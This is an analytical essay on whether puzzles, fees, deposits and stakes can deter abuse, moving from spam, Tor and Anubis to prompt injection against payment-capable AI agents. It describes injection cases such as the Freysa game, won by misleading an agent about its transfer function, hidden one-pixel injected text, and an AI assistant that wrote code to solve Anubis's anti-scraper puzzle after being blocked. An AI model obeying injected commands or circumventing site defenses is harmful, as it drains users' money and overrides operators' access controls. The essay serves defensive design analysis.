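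These figures come from one provider on one day, and the global averages behind them are rough. Better data would probably not have made the scheme workable, though, because Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a margin of many thousands. Spam was also a favorable case for a cost requirement, since spammers earned so little per message that a fraction of a cent should have been enough to deter them. Universal proof of work still looked impractical, because honest senders differ so much in how much they send and because spammers could make other people's computers do the work. The owner of a stolen machine pays for its electricity, so the spammer no longer bears the cost. But each machine can do only 24 hours of computing a day, so a hard enough puzzle still limits how much he can send.

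### Fairer puzzles and fewer of them

Back saw an early copy of the paper and answered it in the email *Re: 3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004). His main objection was that a sender need not compute a proof-of-work stamp for every message. He thought most email probably passes between people who already know each other, though he had no figures for this. A system could therefore require a stamp only for the first contact, and that stamp could take much more computation. He also saw that if the recipient's program automatically accepted anyone who had sent one stamp, a spammer could do the same and then send freely. The recipient would have to do something, such as reply, before the program accepted messages without stamps.

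He conceded more points than he refuted. Online shops write to many new customers, so exempting mail between acquaintances from proof of work would not help them, and he called this a problem for the whole approach. He expected spam to continue with better targeting, as paper junk mail does despite the cost of printing and postage. By then he was using Hashcash in a milder way, with filters counting a stamp in an email's favor but not requiring one for delivery.

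A puzzle that took ten seconds on a fast desktop computer of the time could take an hour on a Palm Pilot, a handheld organizer. In *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, Dwork, Goldberg and Naor tried to make the puzzle fairer by making fetching data from memory the slow step, because computers differ much less in how quickly they fetch data than in how quickly they calculate. Their puzzle ran only about four times slower on a 233 MHz television set-top box than on a 3.06 GHz workstation, a factor that Laurie and Clayton had already allowed for. This helps people with old computers, but spammers can still use stolen computers to solve the puzzle as well as the owners could.

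### Puzzles priced by reputation

Debin Liu and Jean Camp proposed giving senders puzzles of different difficulty, a scheme Liu set out in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (2007). An unknown sender starts with a hard puzzle, because more than 95% of mail from unfamiliar internet addresses was malicious. The puzzle becomes easy after several legitimate emails, but as soon as the system detects a spam message from that sender, it becomes hard again for a set period. Liu simulated this with a detector that recognized 99% of spam and mistook 1% of legitimate email for spam. The puzzles took spammers an average of 349 seconds per message and legitimate senders 52 seconds.

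The spammers' figure is close to the 346 seconds that Laurie and Clayton had called for, and most legitimate senders could tolerate 52 seconds. But the simulation assumes a detector that already tells the two groups apart by reputation, and the computation is only a penalty based on the result. A plain filter with the same error rates would stop 99 of every 100 spam messages and lose one legitimate email in 100. The puzzle instead makes spammers compute for less than seven times as long as legitimate senders. Without the detector, the system could not assign different puzzles to the two groups, and everyone would face the uniform puzzle that Laurie and Clayton had rejected.

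The penalty may still be useful when the detector is wrong. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* (2007), proposed having an ordinary spam filter require about an hour of computing for each suspicious message and none for the rest. If the filter were right 99.9% of the time, legitimate senders would spend an average of 3.6 seconds per email. A filter can't sensibly reject every message with a 5% chance of being spam, but it could require work for those messages, and honest senders could get through by doing it. An agent could similarly require work for doubtful requests instead of refusing them, but it would first need another way to tell which requests are doubtful.

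Levine (2006), in *Another try at proof-of-work e-postage*, objected that spammers would adapt, since they had large reserves of hijacked machines and could check which ones had good reputations before sending from them. He had already heard of spammers switching machines when one was blacklisted. An attacker who hijacks a computer with a good history also gets the smaller proof-of-work requirement that comes with it, and the owner is left with the damaged reputation.

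According to Clayton (2018) in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, nobody implemented Liu and Camp's proposal. He thought it lacked the simplicity of an email that carries its own proof. Levine recalls Dwork agreeing that hijacked machines had made proof of work unusable, although Clayton remembers her as positive about its prospects in 2004.

Email providers controlled spam mainly by judging senders and messages, which didn't require senders to show that they were sincere. The first systems used blacklists of known spammers' addresses and whitelists of trusted ones. As Liu describes, later systems updated these lists automatically, scored each message on how likely it was to be spam, and sometimes considered whom the sender usually wrote to. By 2004 the best commercial filters had reduced the spam a person received to about 6% of the amount of legitimate email they received.

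### Flooding attacks on Tor

Client puzzles, which a visitor must solve before a server will deal with it, have had more success in protecting servers from overload. Tor is a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing traffic through volunteers' computers. An onion service is a site inside that network that can't see its visitors' internet addresses. This protects whistleblowers and journalists, but it also stops the site from blocking attackers by address. Each connection request makes the site do a good deal of work, so an attacker can overload it by sending many requests.

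The Tor Project introduced a puzzle to defend against these floods in August 2023. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023) explains that the puzzle is switched off in normal conditions. When requests pile up, the site announces a difficulty, visitors' software solves puzzles in the background, and the site prioritizes the requests with the most work behind them. A solution initially takes 5 to 30 milliseconds, but it can take about a minute under heavy attack.

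Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, tested Tor's client puzzle on the live network by attacking their own onion service for 24 hours with 30 processor cores. Without the puzzle, most attempts to visit the site failed to connect within 90 seconds. With it, visitors waited only a few seconds longer than the usual ten or so. Client puzzles have been rare elsewhere because they burden legitimate visitors. Tor's users are used to waiting, but Lee and colleagues note that even a few seconds can frustrate people on the ordinary web.

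The defense works because a visitor needs one connection and an attacker needs thousands. It doesn't depend on who the visitor is or what she wants. Software solves the puzzle without any human involvement, although the 2023 announcement described a solved puzzle as proof that a user is genuine and not a bot. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* more carefully describes the scheme as a way to prioritize effort, "but not a way to verify users". In its example, a news site publishes a very popular article and a huge crowd of readers arrives. Even if all of them are willing to solve puzzles, many will fail to connect, just as they might during an attack.

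Hijacked computers are a problem here too. The Tor Project answers that using one still has an opportunity cost, because the attacker could mine cryptocurrency with it or sell access to it. It adds that owners notice when a laptop's fans run constantly. Laurie and Clayton had expected owners not to notice, because a virus can solve puzzles at low priority when the owner isn't using the processor. The Tor Project aims only to stop small and medium attacks, so its answer may be good enough.

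Lee and colleagues also found a way to make a site raise its puzzle difficulty when it isn't overloaded. The site reviews its queue at regular intervals and raises the difficulty for everyone if difficult requests are still waiting. An attacker can trigger this by sending a short burst of solved puzzles just before the review. For about $1.20 of rented computing, they raised the difficulty from zero to 27,636. A fast desktop computer then took more than 30 seconds on average to connect, and the average on two phones exceeded the 90-second limit. The Tor Project acknowledged in a 2025 proposal for a new way of setting the difficulty that such attacks could make the puzzle itself a means of denying service. Lee and colleagues argue that no setting removes the problem entirely, because a site that resists false alarms will respond more weakly to real floods.

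### Anubis and web scrapers

Many websites now use puzzles to deter scrapers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk, often to train AI models. The best-known system is Anubis, free software that makes each new visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it can reach the site.

Ormandy's *Anubis* (2025) describes solving one of these puzzles after it blocked him from the Linux kernel's mailing-list archive. At the default difficulty, the hash must begin with four hexadecimal zeros (16 zero bits), which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. His short program found a solution in 0.017 seconds, when its counter reached 47,224, and the site then gave him access for a week. He estimated that a free Google virtual machine could solve one puzzle for each of 11,508 sites, his guess at the number using Anubis, in about six minutes. He could also reuse the same solution the next day,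 because Anubis did not keep the record of used solutions that Back had called for. The maintainer fixed this within minutes of his report.

Some scrapers spread their requests over many addresses and would need a solution for each, which one commenter objected that Ormandy's estimate ignored. Another commenter, a website operator using the name Symbiote, reported more than a million requests from over 500,000 addresses, apparently belonging to hacked computers. At Ormandy's speed, a single machine could produce 500,000 solutions in a little over four hours, which is still little computation. If the addresses do belong to hacked computers, each one can solve its own puzzle in a fraction of a second.

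Scrapers may even need less computing time per puzzle than people's browsers do. In *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, Zakaria (2026) describes asking an AI assistant to read the same archive. When Anubis blocked it, the assistant wrote a program to solve the puzzle. He estimates that such a program needs about 1.3 milliseconds at the default difficulty, while the code in an ordinary browser needs about 130 milliseconds and the person waits one to five seconds for everything to load. His figures are rough, but they reverse the pattern in Spence's job market, where the credential cost less for the productive applicants whom employers wanted. A harder puzzle would not help, because if it required two more zeros, a browser would need more than half a minute and the scraper's program a third of a second, at the speeds Zakaria assumes. The scraper can also fetch thousands of pages with one solution,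 which is the kind of saving on bulk work that Dwork and Naor wanted to rule out.

Anubis stops some scrapers, apparently because they can't run its puzzle rather than because of the amount of computation it takes. Its developer explains in *Block AI scrapers with Anubis* that the most common scrapers can't run JavaScript, which the puzzle requires. A scraper that solves the puzzle gets in, because by then it is "functionally a browser".

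The best measurements fit this explanation. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, sent twelve automated tools to test websites with various defenses. Anubis blocked the three simple scrapers, which can't run JavaScript, though it may have blocked them partly because of the names they gave. In every configuration tested, it let through the three tools that control a real browser and all six AI agents. The experiment measured whether a tool could get in, so it doesn't show how much Anubis would slow a scraper that needed millions of solutions. Fayolle and colleagues could still distinguish all the agents from human visitors by technical traces in their connections and browsers, including the agents that had passed every defense.

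Codeberg, a site that hosts software projects, had a similar experience. According to Scrappey's *what is anubis firewall*, a page by a company that sells scraping tools, Codeberg reported in August 2025 that Anubis had blocked most scraping for several months before many bots could solve it. If the computation required for each visit had deterred the bots, it would have continued to do so, so Anubis seems to have worked because the bots had not yet been programmed to solve it.

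### Many requests and a single command

According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), these puzzles are meant to raise the cost of large-scale abuse and protect a service's capacity. A site can also limit volume without a puzzle. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets websites admit automated visitors and limit their request rate without tying a request to a particular sender.

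Prompt injection doesn't require sending many messages. At Laurie and Clayton's figure of $1 a day for a machine, even their 346-second puzzle costs only about 0.4 cents to solve. Delivering the injection to Bunq's assistant cost several times as much, at two euro cents. The thief in the earlier example would spend up to $25 on an attempt. A puzzle that cost him that much would occupy one of those machines for 25 days, and the user would also have to solve it for an action worth $2 to her.

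Requiring senders to solve a puzzle for each message could still reduce the number of agents an attacker reaches in a day. This would help against campaigns that send the same injection to thousands of inboxes and rely on a few successes. It would do little for the baker if one of those messages reached her agent, because the agent could lose her money by obeying a single injected command.

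## Fees and deposits: whom they deter

When a puzzle is too easy to deter anyone, a service can charge a fee or require a deposit instead, which the requester loses only if the request is judged abusive. Raymond, in *Pay For E-mail Crowd Missing the Point*, argued that such deposits could put senders "at risk" while email stayed free.

A fee costs an honest user and a thief the same amount, but a deposit can cost the thief far more even if both put down the same sum. Let *D* be the deposit, *h* the chance that an honest user loses it by mistake, and *k* the chance that a false requester loses it. On average, the deposit costs the user *hD* and the false requester *kD*. As before, *V* is what the agent's action is worth to the user and *sG* is what an attempt is worth to the attacker. The user will post the deposit and the attacker won't when

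*sG*/*k* < *D* < *V*/*h*.

A fee is a deposit that is always lost, so *h* and *k* both equal 1. No fee could work in the earlier example, where the action was worth $2 to the user and an attempted theft was worth $25 to the thief. But any deposit between about $42 and $200 would work if thieves lost it 60% of the time and honest users lost it 1% of the time. At $100, the thief would lose an average of $60 on an attempt worth $25, while the user would lose an average of $1 on an action worth $2. If thieves lost the deposit only 10% of the time, no deposit would work, because it would have to be above $250 to deter them and below $200 for the user to post it.

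### The attention bond

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond", a deposit on messages from strangers. The recipient sets a price, and a stranger's message reaches her only if he deposits that amount. After reading the message, she alone decides whether to keep the money or return it.

Suppose the baker asks strangers for a two-cent deposit, the amount Van Alstyne suggested in BU Today's *How to kill spam dead in its tracks*. A company that sells ovens writes to 10,000 bakers with the same policy, and 5% of them keep the money, which costs the company $10. A spammer writes to the same bakers about fake watches, and 90% keep the money, which costs him $180. Even at the highest price in Laurie and Clayton's figures, 0.1 cents per email, advertisers would pay him only $10 for the mailing. The percentages are invented,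 but they show why a deposit costs honest senders less than postage does. Two-cent postage would also deter the spammer, but it would cost the oven company $200.

The baker can stop asking for a deposit once she knows a sender, so the deposit burdens only the first contact. It also gives senders a reason to choose their recipients carefully, since they already know what a message says and she has to read it to find out.

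Loder and colleagues compared the bond with a flat tax on every message. In their model with two kinds of sender, the tax helps only if it drives out one kind altogether, and the senders with less to gain per message are the ones who leave. If senders of unwanted mail have more to gain, the tax drives out the welcome senders first. The bond does at least as well as the tax in this model, unless the recipients who like the less valuable kind of message are willing to give it up entirely. Thevaranjan and a colleague also favored bonds, using a marketing model (Syracuse University, 2008).

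A weakness of the bond is that the recipient profits from keeping it. Let *S* be the most that a type of sender can gain from a message, after the cost of sending it, and *R* the average value of such messages to the recipient, after the cost of reading them. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, a self-interested recipient does best to take an average of ½(*S* − *R*) from each message of that type. Suppose welcome senders can gain up to 10 cents and their messages are worth 3 cents to the recipient, while unwelcome senders can gain up to 6 cents and their messages cost her 3 cents. She would take an average of 3.5 cents per message from welcome senders and 4.5 cents from unwelcome ones. But if welcome senders could gain up to 14 cents, she would take 5.5 cents from them, so the people she wanted to hear from would pay the most. Loder and colleagues suggest giving forfeited bonds to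 a charity or the government, which would remove her incentive to keep the money.

An attention bond works well against junk mail because the recipient is the best judge of whether a message wasted her time, but she is a much worse judge of whether it contains a prompt injection. If the injected text is white and one pixel high, she won't see it, and she may release the deposit before she notices that money is missing. To deter the thief in the example above, the baker would also have to ask every stranger for a deposit of more than $42 instead of two cents.

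### Whether a price makes a message more credible

*Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam*, by Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, reports two laboratory experiments on email postage. Senders who had to pay became more selective and sent fewer messages. According to Loder and colleagues' summary, charges that rose with use reduced messages more than a flat charge for access did. But recipients did not treat the postage as a sign that a message was important.

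The result was different in a trial at a large company, where employees could attach some of a limited virtual currency to their emails. The amount had a statistically significant effect on how quickly recipients opened them, according to the abstract that Ascher (2008) quotes. The Scholarly Kitchen (2008) reports that people opened emails with large amounts faster than emails with none, but were surprisingly slow to open those with small amounts.

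The employees chose how much to attach, so a large amount showed that the sender had given up the chance to mark other messages as urgent. Flat-rate postage can't show this, because senders pay the same for every message. Colleagues also have less reason than spammers to exaggerate.

### Bonded Sender and Goodmail

*How Microsoft's Deal with Ironport's Bonded Sender Affects Bulk Emailers* (Roberts, 2004) describes Bonded Sender, a program in which the company IronPort took deposits from bulk mailers. A company went through a screening, paid fees and posted a bond, and participating providers, including Microsoft, then let its mail bypass their spam filters. A commercial sender of 5 million emails a month paid $750 to apply and $2,000 for a year's license, and posted a $1,000 bond. IronPort deducted $20 from the bond for each spam complaint, with a threshold of one complaint per million messages.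 It donated the money to a foundation, much as Loder and colleagues later suggested.

About 50 companies had joined the program by May 2004. The deposit was only about a quarter of what the sender in the example had to put down in the first year, and 50 deductions would have used it up. The program helped its members. Return Path, which bought it in 2005, said that delivery rates for 20 of its clients rose by an average of 20% (Davis, 2005, *Return Path*). But the following year, the company stopped requiring a deposit, toughened its compliance standards and renamed the program Sender Score Certified (Gupta, 2006, *Return Path Drops Bond Requirement*).

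Some people who relied on the list apparently didn't notice. In 2008, the free spam filter SpamAssassin still gave extra credit to listed senders. Scheidell (2008), in *too many FP's for RCVD_IN_BSP_TRUSTED*, complained to its developers about spam from one of them. One developer defended the credit because a listed spammer would "lose real money" after complaints. Another found that the old complaint page now led to marketing material and saw no obvious way to report anyone. Internet providers apparently had a channel for complaints, but other users of the filter had none until an address opened for them, by February 2009. Even a large bond would not have deterred a sender whose victims had no way to complain.

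Goodmail instead charged bulk mailers between a quarter of a cent and one cent per message, according to BU Today, and AOL and Yahoo delivered those messages without filtering them. Van Alstyne predicted in his interview that this would reduce fraudulent mail but increase advertising, because companies with real products could afford a penny per message.

Yahoo's experience seems to support his view. It stopped giving Goodmail's customers preferred delivery in February 2010, saying it wanted more control over incoming mail. *Yahoo stops offering preferred delivery to Goodmail certified email* (2010), a post on the email-delivery blog Word to the Wise, inferred that Goodmail was certifying companies whose mail Yahoo's users did not want. Its author had repeatedly asked one of Goodmail's founders how the company would police its paying customers, and got only vague answers.

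Goodmail closed in February 2011 after talks with a buyer collapsed, Netimperative reported. Word to the Wise's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011) explains that most reputable senders did not need it because their mail already reached the inbox. Some customers were reluctant to adopt it even when it was free. In the condition for a fee, *V* was small for honest senders because they had a free alternative. A sender whose mail the filters would otherwise have blocked had more to gain from paying.

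Charging ordinary people for email would have been harder still. Van Alstyne expected his bond to spread quickly once major providers adopted it, but he said it needed a critical mass to start. In 2004, Levine, a longtime critic, listed transaction costs, payment settlement and identity as the main obstacles, and in 2009 he added that spammers could use hijacked computers to steal other people's postage. In *History of the Economics of the Internet?* (2026), Levine still calls e-postage one of the "superficially appealing bad ideas" that won't go away.

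### Address poisoning on Ethereum

Cryptocurrency networks charge every sender. On Ethereum, a public ledger for digital money, the fee for each transaction depends on demand. Fraudsters pay this fee to run a scam called address poisoning. Ethereum addresses are long, and most wallet apps show only the beginning and end. After someone makes a transfer, a fraudster creates an address that looks the same as the recipient's in this shortened form. He uses it to put a tiny or fake transfer into the victim's history, hoping the victim will later copy the wrong address from there. One victim lost about $70 million this way in May 2024, according to *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

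Ethereum's Fusaka upgrade on December 3, 2025 created something close to a natural experiment. According to The Defiant, an average transaction cost roughly 50 cents shortly before the upgrade and about 20 cents after it. The developers had not expected these fees to change significantly. Etherscan's *Address Poisoning Attacks Are Rising on Ethereum* compares the number of "dust" transfers in the 90 days before and after the upgrade. Dust transfers are those of less than one cent for the three dollar-based currencies in the table, and those below 0.00001 ether for ether, Ethereum's own currency.

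| Currency | Dust transfers before | Dust transfers after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | 4.2 million | 29.9 million | 612% |
| USDC | 2.6 million | 14.9 million | 473% |
| DAI | 0.14 million | 0.81 million | 470% |
| Ether | 104.5 million | 169.7 million | 62% |

Transfers of more than one cent in the three dollar-based currencies stayed fairly stable, so a general rise in their use doesn't explain the surge. Coin Metrics' *Ethereum's Post Fusaka Activity Surge* also found that dust in USDT and USDC grew from 3–5% of all Ethereum transactions to 10–15%. One address sent nearly 3 million dust transfers worth about $5,175 in total. The figures strongly suggest that attackers responded to the lower fee, but they don't show exactly how much poisoning it caused, because some dust is legitimate and the upgrade changed more than the fee.

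The higher fee had still not stopped attackers. Dau and colleagues counted about 56 million poisoning attempts between November 2022 and May 2025, of which 4,209 succeeded, or roughly one in 13,400. Victims lost $166 million, about $2.95 per attempt, or $1.71 without the $70 million theft. If attempts were still worth that much late in 2025, a 50-cent fee was too low to deter the average attacker. A single transaction can also carry many attempts. Coin Metrics found one that sent dust to 12 people. At $1.71 per attempt, only a fee above $20 would have made that transaction unprofitable, and ordinary users would have to pay such a fee too.

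Etherscan also cites an earlier study, covering July 2022 to June 2024, that found about 253 million poisoning attempts on BSC, a cheaper network, and 17 million on Ethereum. Losses averaged 1.8 cents per attempt on BSC and $4.57 on Ethereum. This is consistent with attackers adding attempts until another one is barely worth its fee, although the two networks also have different users. Total losses were much lower on BSC, at $4.5 million compared with $79 million, so lower fees and more attempts do not necessarily lead to larger total losses.

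A fee doesn't reliably keep people out, even when it exceeds what they can expect to gain. In *There Will Be Spam*, Pahari, Messias and Torres (2026) counted transactions whose only effect on the ledger was the sender's fee. These transactions made up 2.6% of the total on Ethereum, but 24% on Optimism and 37% on Base, two networks with lower fees. Most of those on Optimism and Base came from trading bots that were guessing at opportunities. Most of the bots that bet on price differences lost money after paying the fees for their failed guesses.

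### Paying to command an agent

Freysa, a game that opened in November 2024, tested what happens when people pay to give an agent commands. The agent controlled a pool of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to release it. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and whoever persuaded it to transfer the money could keep it. In *0xfreysa/agent*, Willison described the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive and noted that the agent's instructions and source code were public.

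The first message to the Freysa AI agent cost $10, and each message raised the price of the next by 0.78%. The game added 70% of the fees to the prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that 195 people had sent 482 messages when one of them won by misleading the agent about what its transfer function did. The winner received $47,316.05. The last message cost $449.22, according to The Block's *Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans*.

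At that price, a message was worth sending for anyone with at least a 0.95% chance of winning. Only one of the 482 messages succeeded, or about 0.2%, and a 0.2% chance at the final prize was worth $98. The fee was therefore more than four times what an average message was worth by then, but it didn't deter the person who won. A service that set its fee by the average attacker's chance of success would likewise fail to deter attackers with much better odds.

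The fees also increased the reward for a successful attack. Once the game had run for a while, its rules kept the prize at roughly 90 times the current price of a message, so a player never needed much more than a 1% chance of winning for a message to be worth sending. A bank that charged for transfers would not add the fees to the money a thief could take, so its fee could rise to match the thief's expected gain.

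Freysa differs from ordinary use in other ways too. The game invited attacks, and some players may have paid for fun. It also had no users who wanted a legitimate transfer, so we can't tell from it how many of them a fee would have deterred. The operators concluded that the price had scared many people away, and they capped it at $20 in the second game. Someone won that game's $12,920 prize in a similar way. At the cap, a player needed only a 0.15% chance of winning to break even.

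### Stakes for agents

Some proposals require a deposit, or stake, from an agent's owner. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, describe a system in which agents with different owners work together and hire each other. Each agent has a human owner on record, who loses some or all of a stake if the agent misbehaves. In the notation used above, cheating doesn't pay when

*k* × *D* × *r* > *G*,

where *k* is the chance of detection, *D* is the stake, *r* is the share of the stake that the owner forfeits and *G* is the profit from cheating. The formula is a requirement for the design, not an experimental finding. The paper sets out an experiment with up to 1,000 agents, for which Ruan and Zhang had yet to choose a language model.

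The table shows the smallest stake that removes the profit from a $500 theft. This stake grows quickly as detection gets worse. The last column assumes that the system wrongly punishes one honest job in 1,000.

| Chance of detection | Stake if the owner forfeits all of it | Stake if the owner forfeits half | Average loss to an honest owner per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $556 | $1,111 | $0.56 |
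| 50% | $1,000 | $2,000 | $1 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $5 |
| 1% | $50,000 | $100,000 | $50 |

An honest owner will not accept an average loss of more than $2 on a job worth $2 to him. With full forfeiture, the stake can be at most $2,000, so the system has to detect at least 25% of thefts. These limits leave out the cost of tying up the money, which would also be high for small jobs. At 1% detection, the owner would have to set aside $50,000 for a $2 job.

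Better detection is expensive too, because someone has to investigate. In AgentCity, a panel of at least five human adjudicators decides on sanctions. Such a panel might make sense for a large contract, but it would cost far more than most errands people give their agents.

A stake also deters only the person who would lose it. It gives an owner a reason to supervise his agent and secure it against attack. But if an outsider takes control of the agent through prompt injection, the owner may lose the stake while the outsider loses nothing.

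### Whether a price sorts people by wealth

A common objection to fees and deposits is that they favor people with money. *V*, the amount a user would pay for an action, depends on how much money she has as well as how much she wants the action. Suppose a service charges €5 for each transfer an agent makes. A company's financial controller would hardly notice the fee, and a well-funded thief would pay it without hesitation. A pensioner who wants to send her grandson €20 may decide not to pay, although she means the transfer just as much as the controller does.

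The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, raised this objection to Goodmail. It worried that nonprofits with large mailing lists would have to pay or see their email go undelivered. It also pointed out that internet providers received part of the fee, so they would earn more if their filters blocked too much legitimate mail. A company that charged for each of its agents' consequential actions would have a similar reason to classify too many actions as consequential.

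Van Alstyne conceded his bond would restrict speech somewhat. But he argued the alternative was worse, because spam made up 60–80% of email and could drown out people who had something to say. He also thought users would switch providers if they stopped receiving mail they wanted. EFF was less hopeful, since many people use the address that comes with their broadband and may never learn that a message went missing.

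A deposit is easier on poorer users than a fee because they usually get it back. But they still need the money up front, and wrongly losing it hurts them more. A company that posts thousands of $100 deposits can treat a few wrongful losses as a business expense, but someone with $150 in her account might not risk even one deposit. Discounts can help. Bonded Sender offered a $375 fee and a $250 bond to nonprofits that sent up to a million emails a month. But a service that offers discounts has to check who qualifies, or attackers will claim them too.

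Another answer is to keep a free alternative. AOL and Yahoo promised EFF they would still accept bulk mail for free from senders who followed good practices. This protected nonprofits, but it also gave honest senders less reason to pay for Goodmail. An agent service could similarly let users make transfers themselves at no charge. Nobody would then have to pay to send money, but the service could not charge users more than the convenience of the agent was worth to them.

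## When a hijacked agent pays with the user's money

In the fee examples so far, attackers paid for their own attempts, as the players who attacked Freysa did. An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection may not have to, because an agent that can spend its user's money can use it to pay the fee for the action the attacker wants.

### A price the attacker doesn't pay

The earlier condition assumed that the thief pays the whole fee *c* himself. If he bears only a share *w* of it, he will go ahead when

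*sG* > *wc*,

where *sG* is still what an attempt is worth to him on average. In the earlier example, that was $25. If he pays only a tenth of the fee, it has to be above $250 to deter him. If the agent pays with the user's money, *w* is zero and no fee is high enough. The attacker still has to deliver his message, which cost two cents in the test of Bunq's assistant, but that cost stays the same whatever the service charges for the action.

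The service doesn't learn anything from the payment either. An agent pays a fee because the next step of its task requires one, whether the user asked for the transfer or an attacker injected it. Payment is equally common for genuine and false requests, so it doesn't change the odds that a request is genuine. At $10 for each of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, users spend $100,000 on fees and prevent no thefts.

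A high price might make the model examine a request more carefully and refuse some injected commands. But this safeguard would depend on the model's judgment, which prompt injection exploits, and the attacker can include a reason for the fee in the injected text.

The table shows the effect of each kind of cost when a hijacked agent completes a $500 theft. The deposit figures again use the assumption that the service recognizes 60% of thefts as abuse.

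| Cost requirement | What the attacker pays toward it | What the user loses on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $500 |
| $10 fee | $0 | $510 |
| $26 fee, enough to deter a thief who pays it himself | $0 | $526 |
| $100 deposit | $0 | $560 |
| 346-second puzzle on the user's server | $0 | $500 and about 0.4 cents of computing |

As the service gets better at recognizing abuse, victims of hijacking lose their deposits more often, in addition to the stolen money. The service could return deposits to users whose agents were hijacked, but it would then have to distinguish them from users who falsely claim a hijacking.

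This applies to charges on the agent's actions whenever the agent has access to the money used to pay them. It doesn't apply to a fee or deposit that a stranger must pay before the agent reads their message, because the stranger pays with their own money.

### Agents with their own wallets

Many agents already have access to money. An agent can pay for online services through x402, a payment protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. Suppose the baker's agent wants a report on wheat prices that costs 10 cents. When the agent requests the report, the server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price and an address to pay. The agent then sends the request again with a signed payment attached. A company called a facilitator checks and settles the payment, and the server delivers the report. Allen, Whiteside and colleagues describe these steps in *Launching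 the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions*, and Base's *Pay for services with x402* explains that the agent's own wallet signs the payment. The currency is usually a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency that tracks the value of the dollar.

The developer decides whether a person has to confirm each payment. In the toolkit from Cloudflare, the internet company where Allen and colleagues work, the developer can supply a function that prompts the user for confirmation, or leave it out so that the agent pays automatically.

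Allen and colleagues also propose a version of x402 with delayed settlement and call its signature "cryptographic proof of the client's intent". The client is the software that makes the request. Its signature proves that the request came from something with access to the agent's key, and a hijacked agent still has that access.

The signature does limit what happens to the payment afterward. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines what the program that controls a stablecoin checks before it moves money. In a typical x402 payment, the program enforces the recipient, the amount and the expiry time, because the wallet signed them. It doesn't check who submits the payment or which order the payment is for. Of 26,653 payment authorizations sampled on Base, the network that handles most x402 payments, 98.7% were in a form that anyone with the signature could have submitted.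 That person could not have changed the recipient or the amount. But if an injected command chose the recipient before the wallet signed, the program would pay the attacker.

In x402, the seller sets the price and receives the payment. If the attacker runs the server, a higher price doesn't discourage him, because he receives the money.

### Whether anyone would notice

Even if the attacker doesn't pay the fee, the user might notice it. A €50 charge on the baker's statement could lead her to discover that something was wrong.

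The fee adds little warning of theft, because the stolen amount appears on the same statement and is usually much larger. A fee could be more useful for actions that leave no financial trace, such as deleting files or emailing an outsider, but a free notification would reach the user just as quickly and could describe the action, while a charge shows only that one took place. Either way, she finds out afterward, when the files may be gone. If the service held the action for an hour so that she could object, the delay would protect her even without a fee.

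People are also less likely to notice small payments among many others. According to Spark's *x402*, Coinbase had reported 165 million x402 payments worth roughly $50 million by April 2026, an average of about 30 cents each. If the baker's agent makes 200 such payments a day, it spends $60, and an extra dollar looks like ordinary variation.

A fee can also limit the damage by emptying the wallet. If the agent has €50 and each action costs €5, a hijacked agent can take at most ten actions. But a rule that allows ten actions a day has the same effect without spending the user's €50. *Hardening x402* (2026) takes this more direct approach, describing payment software that applies a spending policy to each payment and blocks repeated ones, as a defense against tool results that trick an agent into emptying its wallet.

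### Paying by hand

A stronger reply is that the user could pay the fee herself, from a card or phone that the agent can't use. An injected command could then only trigger a request for payment. If she didn't recognize the transfer, she would refuse to pay, and *f*, the share of false requesters who pay, would fall well below *p*, the share of genuine requesters who pay.

This would work, but mostly because she has to act. The amount matters much less. A one-cent charge would stop the injected transfer as surely as a €10 charge if she looked at what it was for and declined. The attacker pays nothing in either case. A higher price might make her look more carefully, but it wouldn't change the attacker's incentives.

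Payment by hand also has to meet some conditions. The agent must not be able to complete the payment itself, which rules out a card saved in a browser it controls. The user has to pay for each action separately, because money she adds to the agent's wallet on Monday doesn't show that she wants a particular transfer on Thursday. She also needs an accurate description of the action from a source other than the hijacked agent. Each payment interrupts her, which reduces *V* because the agent was supposed to save her time.

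### A purchase under AP2

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides such a separate display and uses signatures and limits instead of a price. According to AP2's home page, Google announced it in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

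A mandate in AP2 is a signed record of what the user has authorized. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items in the cart, and a payment mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for them. The specification also defines a "trusted surface", a screen that shows the user the mandates and gets her consent. The trusted surface must run on predictable code with no language model, so that injected text can't hijack it the way such text could hijack the agent.

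Suppose the baker asks her agent to buy a kitchen scale and stays to approve the purchase. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, this happens in six steps:

1. The agent finds a scale and fills a cart. The merchant signs the checkout, which fixes the items and the price.
2. The agent asks a credential provider, such as the baker's digital wallet, which payment methods she has. It selects one and drafts the two mandates.
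3. The trusted surface shows her the purchase. She confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the surface signs both mandates. Each contains a hash of the merchant's checkout, so neither is valid for a different cart.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the cart and requests payment.
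6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token matches the checkout. The processor and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

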